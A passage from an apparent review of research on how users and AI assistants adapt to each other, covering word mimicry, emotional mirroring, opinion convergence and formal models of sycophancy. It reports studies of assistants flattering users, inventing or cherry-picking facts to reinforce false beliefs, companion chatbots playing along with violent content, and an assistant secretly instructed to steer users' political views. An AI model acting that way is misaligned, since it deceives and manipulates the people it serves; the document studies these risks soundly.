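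Message length is harder to rule out. Going by the token counts, the average English WildChat message is about ten times as long as an Ubuntu message, and length can push the score in either direction. Long replies almost always contain an article, so the user's articles can make little difference. But if long messages tend to get long replies, both will contain more of every kind of word, and the score will rise without any copying. The comparison between ChatGPT and human helpers is therefore less exact than it looks from the decimal places.

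Negation is the only feature on which users accommodated ChatGPT clearly more than people accommodated each other. ChatGPT's own score for negation was also unusually high, and Blevins suggests that one high score may be causing the other. If so, this is a small example of a feedback loop in ordinary conversation, but the scores aren't enough to establish this.

### Why the assistant copies so much

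An earlier experiment suggests that this mimicry does not come from training for approval, though such training does make models more agreeable. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had sixteen open models take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues, and compared each reply with what the original speaker had said. The models often matched the other speaker more closely than the human had. Models that had only learned to continue text generally copied more than versions further trained to follow instructions. Names were an exception, which the instruction-trained models repeated more often than people did.

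Assistants therefore seem to copy style mainly because they learn to predict text that fits what came before, and later training partly reduces this. This makes copying a poor sign of sycophancy, since an assistant can adopt a user's vocabulary while disagreeing with every claim, or flatter the user in a very different style.

### Does the similarity build up?

Blevins also tested whether the scores rose as conversations went on, and found no consistent pattern. Of 32 trends (two speakers and two kinds of feature in each of eight languages), ten were statistically significant. Only five remained significant under a stricter test, and four of those were declines.

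The two sides can keep growing more alike while the score stays flat. If a user picks up one new word from every reply and keeps it, the rate of copying is the same in the tenth exchange as in the first, but the user has gone from one borrowed word to ten. The score resembles the fixed fraction in the averaging model, not the gap. The score would also stay flat if the user dropped each borrowed word one message later, although the borrowed words would then not build up.

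Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, measured the build-up more directly, in 1,319 English WildChat conversations with GPT-4o. They measured how often ten kinds of function word appeared in each message, and used this to calculate how similar each user message was to the reply before it. They then subtracted the message's similarity to a random reply from someone else's conversation, to isolate the similarity specific to the user's own conversation. They did the same for the assistant's replies.

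The assistant adapted to the user immediately, while the user adapted gradually. The assistant's extra similarity was highest in its first reply, at 0.171, then fell to about 0.068 and stayed there for the next ten turns. The user's was smaller, averaging 0.037, but it grew by about 0.004 a turn, from roughly 0.02 to 0.05 on the fitted line over ten turns. It was still rising when the measurement ended.

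This growth was small and came almost entirely from two kinds of word, "I" and "you". The similarity rose in only 50.2% of conversations. It did not grow in conversations about code, where the task largely determines the wording, and it grew most in a mixed group that included casual talk, brainstorming and role-play. Chen and colleagues interpret the growth as users adopting GPT-4o's style, which has few first-person pronouns. But the subtraction would remove that kind of change, because a user who drifted toward GPT-4o's general style would also become more similar to the random replies. The remaining growth must come from something particular to each conversation, such as two characters in a role-play settling into how they address each other.

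People talking to each other don't usually grow more similar in their language either. In 500 telephone conversations between strangers, Chen and colleagues found that similarity in function words fell slightly over time, perhaps because one person settles into telling and the other into listening. Phone calls differ too much from typed messages for a close comparison, but the result is a reason not to assume that people naturally converge in a good conversation.

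Two other studies suggest that copying words is only a small part of adapting to a partner. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, an analysis of 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, found that users and the AI converged in meaning about 77% of the time but diverged in language about 57% of the time, and that the AI adapted more than the users did. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) used a game in which one player describes pictures for another to identify. Two people who play several rounds develop a private shorthand, and two models can too, but a person paired with a model did not.

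All the WildChat results come from OpenAI models that have since been replaced. Blevins's sample covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Chen and colleagues' covered mainly GPT-4o. Blevins's conversations had at most ten pairs of messages, Chen and colleagues analysed only about the first ten turns, and neither study followed users from one conversation to the next. A drift of 0.004 a turn could therefore level off by the twentieth turn or continue for weeks.

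### Emotional tone

Emotional mirroring is easiest to see in chats with companion products. For *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 screenshots of such chats that users had posted in 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums for products such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai. They used a program to score each message from 0 to 1 on eight emotions, then estimated how much the chatbot's score rose with that of the preceding user message.

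| Emotion | Rise in the chatbot's score per one-point rise in the user's |
|---|---|
| Joy | 0.333 |
| Love | 0.308 |
| Optimism | 0.191 |
| Sadness | 0.166 |
| Disgust | 0.118 |
| Anger | 0.113 |
| Fear | 0.089 |
| Surprise | 0.068 |

Every slope is positive, so the chatbots did follow their users' emotions, about three times as closely for joy and love as for anger. If one user message scores 0.6 higher on anger than another, the reply to it scores about 0.07 higher. Chu and colleagues also found that after a user's first burst of an emotion, the reply showed more of that emotion than the chatbot's average, which they describe as amplification. But a reply can exceed the chatbot's average and still show less of the emotion than the user did. On average, the chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than their users and more joy and optimism, so they seem to mirror users with a bias toward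 positive emotions.

Despite their cheerfulness, the chatbots played along in roughly 60% to 70% of cases when users wrote something violent or sexual. These figures are uncertain because the labels from the model that categorized the replies matched those of human raters only 61% of the time.

These screenshots can't show that users and chatbots influence each other. Chu and colleagues estimated the slope from the user's message to the chatbot's reply, but not from the reply to the user's next message. The excerpts average five or six turns, which leaves little time for anyone's mood to change. Users also chose which moments to post, and a chatbot matching an outburst makes a better post than one changing the subject. For most of the emotions, the user was the first to show a strong reaction, but that may only reflect where the screenshot began. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that longer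 exchanges might show more influence from chatbot to user.

Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, measured how users and a chatbot matched each other's emotional tone. They had 334 Americans hold three conversations of about five minutes each with a GPT-4 chatbot, on assigned topics ranging from gratitude to depression. Another copy of GPT-4 rated the tone of each message from very negative to very positive. After accounting for each side's own previous message, each side's tone predicted the tone of the other's next message with a coefficient of 0.35. The link in tone was therefore about equally strong in both directions, unlike the lopsided copying of words.

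The chatbot's previous message accounted for 46% of the explained variation in the user's tone on positive topics and 69% on negative ones. The chatbot was more positive than the user in 90% of cases, and on negative topics users' tone moved toward the chatbot's. Afterwards, users reported being happier than 193 other people who had written journal entries on the same topics, and the difference was largest for the most negative topics.

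Users' tone would probably have improved somewhat anyway. Someone asked to describe a time they felt very low starts near the bottom of the scale, and almost anything they write next will be less negative. Users' tone also became slightly less positive on positive topics, which fits the same explanation. The journal writers made only one entry on each topic, so we can't tell from them how tone would have changed without a chatbot. Even so, this is the best evidence that assistants and users influence each other's emotional tone within a conversation, and the influence here was mostly benign. The conversations averaged fewer than four exchanges, so we can learn little from them about someone who returns every night in the same low mood.

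### Words that outlast the conversation

An assistant's imitation of its user mostly ends when the context is cleared, but a person can carry borrowed words into later conversations, including those with other people. Written text is poor evidence of this, because the writer may have pasted in what the assistant wrote. A review, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), cites an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) identified, for each language, the 20 words that GPT-4.1 mini overused most when continuing news sentences. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, use of these words in real news rose by 15.1% on average, while use of comparison words fell by 4.5%, but again nobody can tell from the text how many of the words a journalist chose.

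Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing because it rarely contains pasted text. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22 million words of conversational science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Of 20 words that language models favour, 14 became more common and 6 became less common. Overall, use of these words rose moderately, while their synonyms showed no clear trend. Use of "delve" rose by 47%, but only from about three to four uses per million words, so the increase could be due to chance. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the overall shift.

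Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) make a stronger case for a causal effect in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They used 737,083 hours of podcasts, in a dataset they have since extended to April 2026, and kept only episodes that a classifier labelled as spontaneous. To estimate how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT, they built a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates, the effect disappeared.

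The podcasts can't show how the speakers came to use the words. They might have used ChatGPT themselves, read text it wrote, or heard the words from other people. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After the game and three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 23% of the time if it had used the alternative. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

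This is good evidence that a conversation with a chatbot can change a person's speech without their noticing. The test came only minutes after the game, so it doesn't show that people keep using the words. The effect is about as large as in studies of people talking to each other. The scale is different, though, because millions of people talk to the same few models and may pick up the same words.

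The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a general sample, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated. By then the press and social media had made "delve" well known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's later models used it much less. Less exposure might return a word to its old level, but a fall below that level in spontaneous speech is easier to explain if speakers were avoiding it.

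In writing, developers' changes to the models may matter more. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. Eleven of 17 typical AI words had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, and seven of those eleven had dropped below their earlier level by 2026. According to the study, the fact that only some of the words declined fits better with newer models no longer producing them than with authors becoming more careful. Either way, people's reactions to the models' vocabulary probably helped to change it. This is mutual adaptation on the slowest timescale, between one version of a model and the next. The shifts in register and in measures of diversity in the CHI papers did not reverse when the AI words declined.

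## Do their opinions converge?

When a person and an assistant argue about a controversial topic for about ten minutes, they end up about half as far apart as they began. Most of the change is in the assistant's position, but people also move by roughly half a point on a five-point scale. Such topics seldom come up in ordinary use, though, and a chatbot that spent eight weeks quietly arguing against its users' opinion on one policy hardly changed that opinion.

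### Measuring both sides of a debate

Most research on AI persuasion records only what happens to the person, but Jiang and colleagues recorded the opinions of both the person and the model. They recruited 266 American adults and gave each of them one of 50 topics, such as whether high schools should make community service compulsory. Participants rated how far they agreed, wrote down their reasons, and then spent at least ten minutes in one of three conditions. A control group read a fixed statement against their view and could search the web. The second group debated GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to take the opposite side. The third group debated a personalised version that also had a short description of the participant and their written opinion. At the end, the participants and the model rated their agreement again.

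The table gives the average size of each side's change and the average distance between them, in points on a five-point scale.

| Condition | Change in people | Change in the model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | 0 | 3.42 | 3.44 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 | 3.46 | 1.71 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 | 3.54 | 1.65 |

In 133 of 166 debates between a person and a chatbot, the gap between their opinions shrank without the two swapping positions. The chatbot moved further than the person in 89 of these, and the person moved further in 36. In another eight debates, one side moved so far that the two swapped positions, and in seven of those the person was the one who moved that far. The gap stayed the same or grew in the remaining 25.

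Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely shifted, because those who debated a chatbot changed only 0.12 to 0.18 points more than those who read a statement, a difference well within what chance could produce. But their measure counts a one-point move toward the chatbot's position the same as a one-point move away from it.

The gaps can be used to work out which direction people moved. The model started at one end of the scale, so it could only move toward the user. With the standard chatbot, the gap shrank by 1.75 points, of which the model's movement accounts for 1.19. The other 0.56 must have come from people moving toward the chatbot, and they must have moved slightly further than that if any pairs passed each other. The same subtraction gives 0.42 for the personalised chatbot and almost exactly zero for the control group, where moves toward and away from the statement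 cancelled out.

By these figures, people moved about 16% of the original distance toward the standard chatbot, and the chatbot moved about 34% of it toward them. The chatbot still moved about twice as far as people did, but this is much less than the fifteen-to-one ratio in the averaging model's invented example. The published averages don't give a margin of error for this estimate, so the ratio is only approximate.

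The effect of personalisation is less certain. Jiang and colleagues report that it amplified the shifts on both sides. The model moved 0.29 points more when it had the participant's details, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.17, so the difference could be due to chance. Participants, if anything, moved slightly less toward the personalised chatbot.

### Stories, and what people noticed

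To find out what caused the shifts, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the tactics in every message. People mostly appealed to emotion, and GPT-4o's stance shifted after 40% of those appeals. Personal stories were rarer but were also effective. One participant described doing more community service than anyone else in the class while taking college courses and playing two sports. GPT-4o moved toward supporting compulsory service and built its next arguments around that story. The participant rated the reply as persuasive and said it reinforced their original view.

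That exchange is a small example of the loop, but the general finding about stories is uncertain. In a sample of the labels that a researcher checked, Jiang and colleagues counted 31 correct labels on people's messages and 30 false alarms.

Participants noticed more of the convergence than Jiang and colleagues suggest. They rated how similar the AI's position was to their own, at the start and end, on a nine-point scale. Compared with the control group, perceived similarity rose by 2.3 points with the standard chatbot and 2.9 with the personalised one. The researchers describe this as much smaller than the real change, but they measured the real change on a five-point scale. As a share of each scale, perceived convergence was 29% and 36%, and actual convergence was 44% and 48%, so participants noticed roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of it.

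Participants were worse at judging why the gap closed. Both groups, on average, rated the chatbot's sycophancy near the middle of the scale. People in the control group even reported that the statement had come closer to their view, although its wording never changed.

### Whether the model really gave way

The model's movement is harder to interpret than the people's. GPT-4o had no settled opinion on community service to give up. Its prompt assigned it an extreme position and allowed it to change that position ("may evolve your stance") if the user made compelling points, so some of the movement was compliance with the instructions. The model may also have drifted back toward the moderate answer it would have given without the prompt, whatever the user wrote. A debate in which the user already agreed with the assigned position could have distinguished this drift from the user's influence,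 because a model reverting to moderation would still have moved inward, while one following its user would have stayed at the extreme.

Geng and colleagues found that models changed their answers with no person in the conversation. This makes it plausible that the prompt causes only part of the effect, but doesn't show how much. The measurement is also uncertain because the final position is GPT-4o's rating of itself. In a check of 50 arguments, that rating exactly matched the majority view of two people and GPT-4.1 only 66% of the time.

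The paper also gives its final sample as 259 people, although the three groups add up to 249. The larger number is probably a misprint, since the regressions use group sizes that fit 249, but it is still in the copy prepared for the CHI conference in 2026. The error doesn't affect the results. It matters more that each participant took part in only one session. Both sides changed their stance less often as the debate went on, which fits averaging better than escalation, but nobody asked the participants a week later whether they still held their new opinion.

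### When people give ground

A shift of half a point is not surprising given how persuasive an assistant can be when persuasion is the goal. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found that AI was reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can supply quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

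People may also resist an AI less than they would resist another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of taste, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were easier to persuade, apparently because they thought an AI's position was fixed and saw no point in trying to change it. Jiang and colleagues' debates suggest that this belief is wrong, since the AI's position was easier to change than the person's.

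This influence can make people's beliefs more or less accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. Participants whose model promoted the theory found the model more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards, which is a concern for developers who train models on users' ratings. Instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly weakened their ability to promote conspiracy theories, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief.

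Similar feedback can occur in tasks much simpler than a debate. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2024) in which bias grew as people interacted with AI. This could happen without any flattery. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people call 55% of a set of ambiguous faces sad when the true figure is 50%. A classifier that learns from their answers and can't tell the faces apart will match them most often by always answering "sad". Someone who then adopts its answer for one face in ten will call 59.5% of them sad. With an accurate classifier, the same amount of deference would lower the figure to 54.5%. So deference can amplify or reduce a bias, depending on what the system learned from. Qiu and colleagues caution that the evidence for amplification comes from artificial laboratory tasks, such as sorting images into two categories, which are unlike most use of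 an assistant.

Political opinions may be harder to amplify than judgements about faces. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's stated views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make anyone more confident. If this holds generally, a single conversation with a supportive assistant is not enough to push someone's politics to an extreme, although the finding doesn't rule out an effect from hundreds of conversations.

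### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these experiments guaranteed that the conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the conversation has to arise naturally. They built a chatbot service that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and had people use it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

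Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote on the policy. Chance alone could explain this estimate. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

That is a tenfold difference, and figures from the same experiment make it possible to break it down.

- Only about half of the covert group ever received an argument for the assigned side. Among those who did, the estimated effect was 0.068, twice the average for the group.
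- Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while a covert argument might have been weeks old. Among people whose last opening for the topic came within a day of the final survey, the effect of receiving an argument was 0.14, about twice as large again. This comparison is less secure, because the group depends on what people chose to talk about.
- The remaining difference, between 0.14 and 0.36, probably reflects weaker arguments. The covert assistant could only mention basic income in passing, typically in 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

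Multiplying these factors (2 × 2 × 2.6) gives roughly the tenfold difference. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic. After five weeks only a third had, so they added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the service for all three groups. Still, 40% of the covert group never saw a mention of it. Repetition didn't seem to help. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

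The open conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, close to the 0.56 and 0.42 calculated above from the gaps in Jiang and colleagues' debates. The match may be partly luck, since the topics and scales differed, but both experiments suggest that people move about half a point when they argue directly with a chatbot. They rarely have such arguments, however. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which only 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

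Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to find the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, which should discourage companies from trying this.

The small effect is no reassurance about sycophancy, because the covert assistant argued against its users and had to wait for an opening, whereas a sycophantic assistant agrees with them on whatever subject they bring up. Allan Brooks, for example, raised his mathematics with ChatGPT himself for three weeks. The scarcity of openings therefore limits how far a company can steer its users toward its own cause, but it does little to limit an assistant that reinforces a user's existing preoccupation.

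### From one user to a population

Even small influences could matter if millions of people consult the same model and later versions learn from them. Under the lock-in hypothesis, this feedback leads a group to settle on a false belief once the number of users times λ1 times λ2 exceeds 1.

The threshold comes from following one unit of confidence around the loop. The model sums the confidence of n users, weighted by λ1, so one unit from each user becomes nλ1 units in the model. Each user then adds the model's confidence to their own, weighted by λ2, so the original unit returns as nλ1λ2 units. Over 50 laps, the recycled confidence grows more than a hundredfold if that product is 1.1 and almost disappears if it is 0.9. Users also keep observing the world, but this adds evidence at a steady rate, so recycled confidence that grows exponentially eventually outweighs it. The group's early errors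 then become permanent. In Qiu and colleagues' simulations, groups reached the truth at 0.9 and settled on a false value every time at 1.1.

For a single user, the product is λ1 times λ2, so at least one side would have to trust the other more than itself. This mechanism therefore requires much less trust per person in a crowd than in a private conversation. It also doesn't include flattery, so the case of one user with an agreeable assistant needs a separate Bayesian model.

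Qiu and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with 100 artificial users and one adviser, all played by the small model GPT-4.1-Nano. The adviser read everyone's opinion and broadcast a summary, and the users revised their opinions according to how much they had been told to trust it. On one topic, whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg damaged her legacy by not retiring from the US Supreme Court, opinions started in two camps but were tightly bunched after 200 rounds. However, any group that keeps averaging its opinions will converge. The question also has no agreed right answer, so this convergence doesn't show a false belief taking hold. The simulated users were also probably more alike than 100 people would be, because they all ran on the same model.

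Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat conversations, in which the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after new GPT versions were released and stayed lower. They regard this as the first real-world evidence of a feedback loop that reinforces users' beliefs. Other explanations seem at least as likely. A new version may attract different users or be especially good at a few tasks, such as coding, and either would narrow the topics people write about without changing their beliefs. A sudden drop is also odd if the loop is supposed to shift opinion gradually. In some cases diversity rose over time, which Qiu and colleagues suggest may be because people found more uses for the models.

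There are also objections to the model itself. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the forces it omits, such as fact-checking, are strong enough to prevent lock-in. Lock-in is also supposed to be irreversible, but the beliefs that assistants produce in experiments don't seem to be. Costello and colleagues could undo the ones in their study with a correction. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, an assistant that praised social media shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

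The persuasion experiments also bear on only one of the two weights, λ2. People seem to give an assistant's view real weight when they argue with the assistant directly and hardly any when the view comes up in passing. The experiments don't measure λ1, which depends on how developers use people's writing to train the next model.

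## Can agreement alone lead a rational user to a false belief?

Agreement alone can lead a rational user to a false belief if she mistakes it for independent evidence. In the main formal model, a user who makes that mistake becomes certain of a falsehood in up to half of her conversations, depending on how often the assistant flatters her. A user who allows for flattery runs a much smaller risk. Real people are slow to notice an unreliable adviser unless they can see the right answers. Even so, a few minutes of ordinary sycophantic advice seems to improve their decisions on average.

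Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built the model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to find out whether such beliefs require lazy or wishful thinking. The user in their model has neither fault and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a probability.

### One round of conversation

The user is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model, vaccines are safe, but the user starts out thinking both answers are equally likely, and the assistant doesn't know the answer either. Each round has four steps.

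1. The user voices an opinion, which the model draws at random in proportion to her current belief. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The assistant privately draws two facts, which Chandra and colleagues compare to the day's headlines. Each fact points to the true answer with probability 3/5 and to the false one with probability 2/5.
3. The assistant reports one fact. With probability π it flatters, which means that it gives whichever report most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent the report. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
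4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The assistant only supports whatever the user said last, without trying to convince her of anything in particular, so a lasting false belief is a by-product. In the basic version the user is naive, meaning she assumes every report is a fact chosen at random. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if she reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds.

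### How few reports it takes

A fact that points to the falsehood turns up with probability 3/5 if the falsehood is right and 2/5 if it is wrong. The naive user therefore multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5 each time she hears one, and divides them by 1.5 when she hears a fact on the other side. Starting from even odds, a lead of eleven misleading reports takes her to 98.9%, and a lead of twelve gives

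1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1, or 99.2%

With an impartial assistant, 60% of the reports point to the truth, so the chance that reports pointing the other way ever get twelve ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

Flattery changes this because the reports now depend on what the user believes. Take an assistant that flatters every time but never lies. Chandra and colleagues do not give the following calculation, but it follows from their parameters. Let p be the user's belief in the falsehood. If she voices the falsehood, the assistant can support it unless both facts point to the truth, so it does so with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If she voices the truth, it gives a misleading report only when both facts are misleading, with probability 0.4² = 0.16. The chance that the next report favours the falsehood is therefore

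0.64p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48p

The table compares this with an impartial assistant and with one that always flatters and may invent facts.

| User's belief in the falsehood | Impartial | Always flatters, truthful | Always flatters, may invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40.0% | 30.4% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 40.0% | 49.6% | 70.0% |
| 90% | 40.0% | 59.2% | 90.0% |

With the truthful flatterer, a report is more likely than not to mislead once p, the user's confidence in the false claim, exceeds about 0.71. Each misleading report raises p, which makes the next report more likely to mislead as well. The user passes this threshold when misleading reports outnumber the others by three, since a lead of two raises p to 0.69 and a lead of three raises it to 0.77.

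Crossing it doesn't determine the outcome. By the same arithmetic, and with no limit on the number of rounds, a user at 77% reaches 99% in about 57% of conversations. With an impartial assistant, she would do so in fewer than 3%. When the user starts at 50%, about 15% of conversations with the truthful flatterer end in a spiral. Flattery also helps users who lean the right way. A user at 30% hears fewer misleading reports from a flatterer than from an impartial assistant.

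### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. When the user was naive and the assistant could invent facts, the spiral rate rose from almost zero at π = 0 to 50% at π = 1. It was already significantly above the impartial baseline at π = 0.1. When π is 1, the reports have no connection to the facts, so half the users end up certain of the truth and half end up certain of the falsehood. With the paper's parameters, the opinion a user happens to voice first matches their final belief about three-quarters of the time, so Chandra and colleagues slightly overstate its effect when they write that it decides the outcome.

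An assistant that invents facts could do harm without flattering anyone, so the researchers also simulated one that made random errors at the same rate. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer at every value of π above zero. Whatever the user believes, each report has at most a 50% chance of supporting the falsehood, so there is no tipping point. Even if every report is random, her belief drifts like a running count of coin tosses, where heads lead tails by twelve at some point within 100 tosses about 23% of the time. The difference between 23% and 50% is the part of the risk that comes from agreement.

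Making the assistant truthful lowered the spiral rate for naive users, but the effect was still significant at π = 0.1. A truthful assistant can still support a false belief by choosing which true facts to present. In Ghosh and colleagues' model of echo and flattery, facts picked to suit the user add feedback that grows with the weight she gives to the cited sources. Citations chosen to please a trusting user could therefore make the problem worse.

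How much truthfulness helps depends heavily on how many facts the assistant can choose from. For convenience, Chandra and colleagues gave it only two per round. Each fact points to the truth 60% of the time, so if the assistant drew ten, all ten would point to the truth only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). It could then support the falsehood almost whenever the user voiced it, and would be nearly as dangerous as an assistant that invents facts. Stronger evidence reduces the danger. With two facts per round, the tipping point disappears if each fact points to the truth more than about 71% of the time. A truthful flatterer is therefore most dangerous when the evidence is plentiful and mixed. Real assistants, especially those that search the web, have far more than two facts to choose from, so the simulation probably overstates how much truthfulness protects people.

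### Warning the user

Chandra and colleagues then modeled a user who correctly understands the assistant's strategy. This informed user knows that it may flatter her but not how often, and she begins by treating every value of π as equally likely. During the conversation, she estimates both π and the answer to her question. If the replies match her opinions too often, she raises her estimate of π and gives the reports less weight.

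Her spiral rate was much lower than the naive user's at every value of π, but it was still significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. It declined from π = 0.6 upward. Constant flattery is easy to detect, but an assistant that flatters a third of the time is informative often enough that she keeps learning from it. The drawback of this protection at high π is that a user who has learned to discount the reports stays about 50% confident and never finds out that vaccines are safe.

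With both remedies combined, the informed user still did better than the naive one, but her risk rose with π and was significantly above the baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. A truthful flatterer also caused her more spirals than one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that truthful flattery is harder to detect because selected truths leave fewer statistical traces than inventions.

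Bayes' rule limits this remaining risk. When a reasoner with correct assumptions reaches 99% confidence, she is wrong at most about 1% of the time. The informed user's spiral rate therefore can't exceed about 1% when averaged over all the values of π she considers possible, although it can be higher at a particular value. Chandra and colleagues reply that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a fair point, but the large numbers in their results are all for the naive user, who is "ideal" only in that she reasons perfectly from a false premise about the assistant.

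### Evidence from outside the conversation

The user in the model learns about vaccines only from the assistant. A real user can ask a doctor or read something else, and the model's parameters can be used to calculate how much outside information she would need to start doubting a false belief. Suppose she is nearly certain of the falsehood and also sees unselected outside facts, each as informative as the assistant's. With an assistant that always flatters but stays truthful, 64% of the reports mislead her, so misleading reports outnumber the others by 28 in every 100. Outside facts that point to the truth outnumber those that don't by 20 in every 100. She therefore needs about 1.4 outside facts for each report before her belief in the falsehood starts to fall on average. If the assistant may invent things, she needs five outside facts for each report.

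Ghosh and colleagues likewise found that strong enough outside evidence can reverse a settled false belief. The same three researchers later pointed out that all the earlier models leave out other people. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) simulates a network in which each person hears from an assistant and from neighbours. Without intervention, the whole network kept the false belief, because neighbours who shared the error confirmed it for each other. A few well-connected "teachers" who moved steadily toward the truth eventually led the others out of the false belief. The model's design partly determines this outcome, because the teachers ignore everyone else and so cannot be persuaded back into the error.

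Other people may also be less reliable sources if they have talked to someone who uses a sycophantic assistant. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the Chandra model and had each user talk to a second person afterwards. At a high rate of sycophancy, about 45% of naive users became deluded and almost no informed users did, but informed users still passed on 85% to 95% as much distortion as naive ones. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects users but not the people around them.

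The measure of distortion overstates the harm to listeners. Konigsberg compares the listener's final belief with what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial assistant, so a listener who only learns less counts as distorted. If the assistant always flatters, half the naive users become certain of the truth and half become certain of the falsehood. Taken together, the facts they pass on point to the truth 50% of the time. The facts passed on by an informed user who has stayed undecided also point to the truth 50% of the time, compared with 60% for someone who knows the truth. The informed user is mostly passing on her ignorance rather than a delusion, though the listener still learns less.

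### Do people take the reports at face value?

The naive user would matter little if real people soon noticed that an assistant was unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Among those who saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded people 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Among those who didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, so they did not learn to distrust the always-wrong assistant.

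The instructions had told participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. This weak version of the warning that Chandra and colleagues modelled was not enough without feedback. In the first experiment, even with feedback, an assistant that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 61% of people on the last question, which was one they had felt especially unsure about. Participants who realised that the assistant was often wrong couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

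Jones and colleagues told their assistant to argue for a set answer, and their results concern cases where it disagreed with the participant. The results show that people are poor at judging an adviser's reliability from the conversation alone, but not that they also fail to notice agreement, because a conversation gives different evidence of that.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, came closer to testing agreement itself. In their Bayesian model, the assistant generates examples that would be typical if the user's current hypothesis were true, rather than choosing among facts. They proved that this leaves the average belief of a group unchanged while individual users become more and more certain. If a group starts out giving a false idea a 30% chance on average, the average is still 30% at the end, but by then most members are close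 to certain one way or the other.

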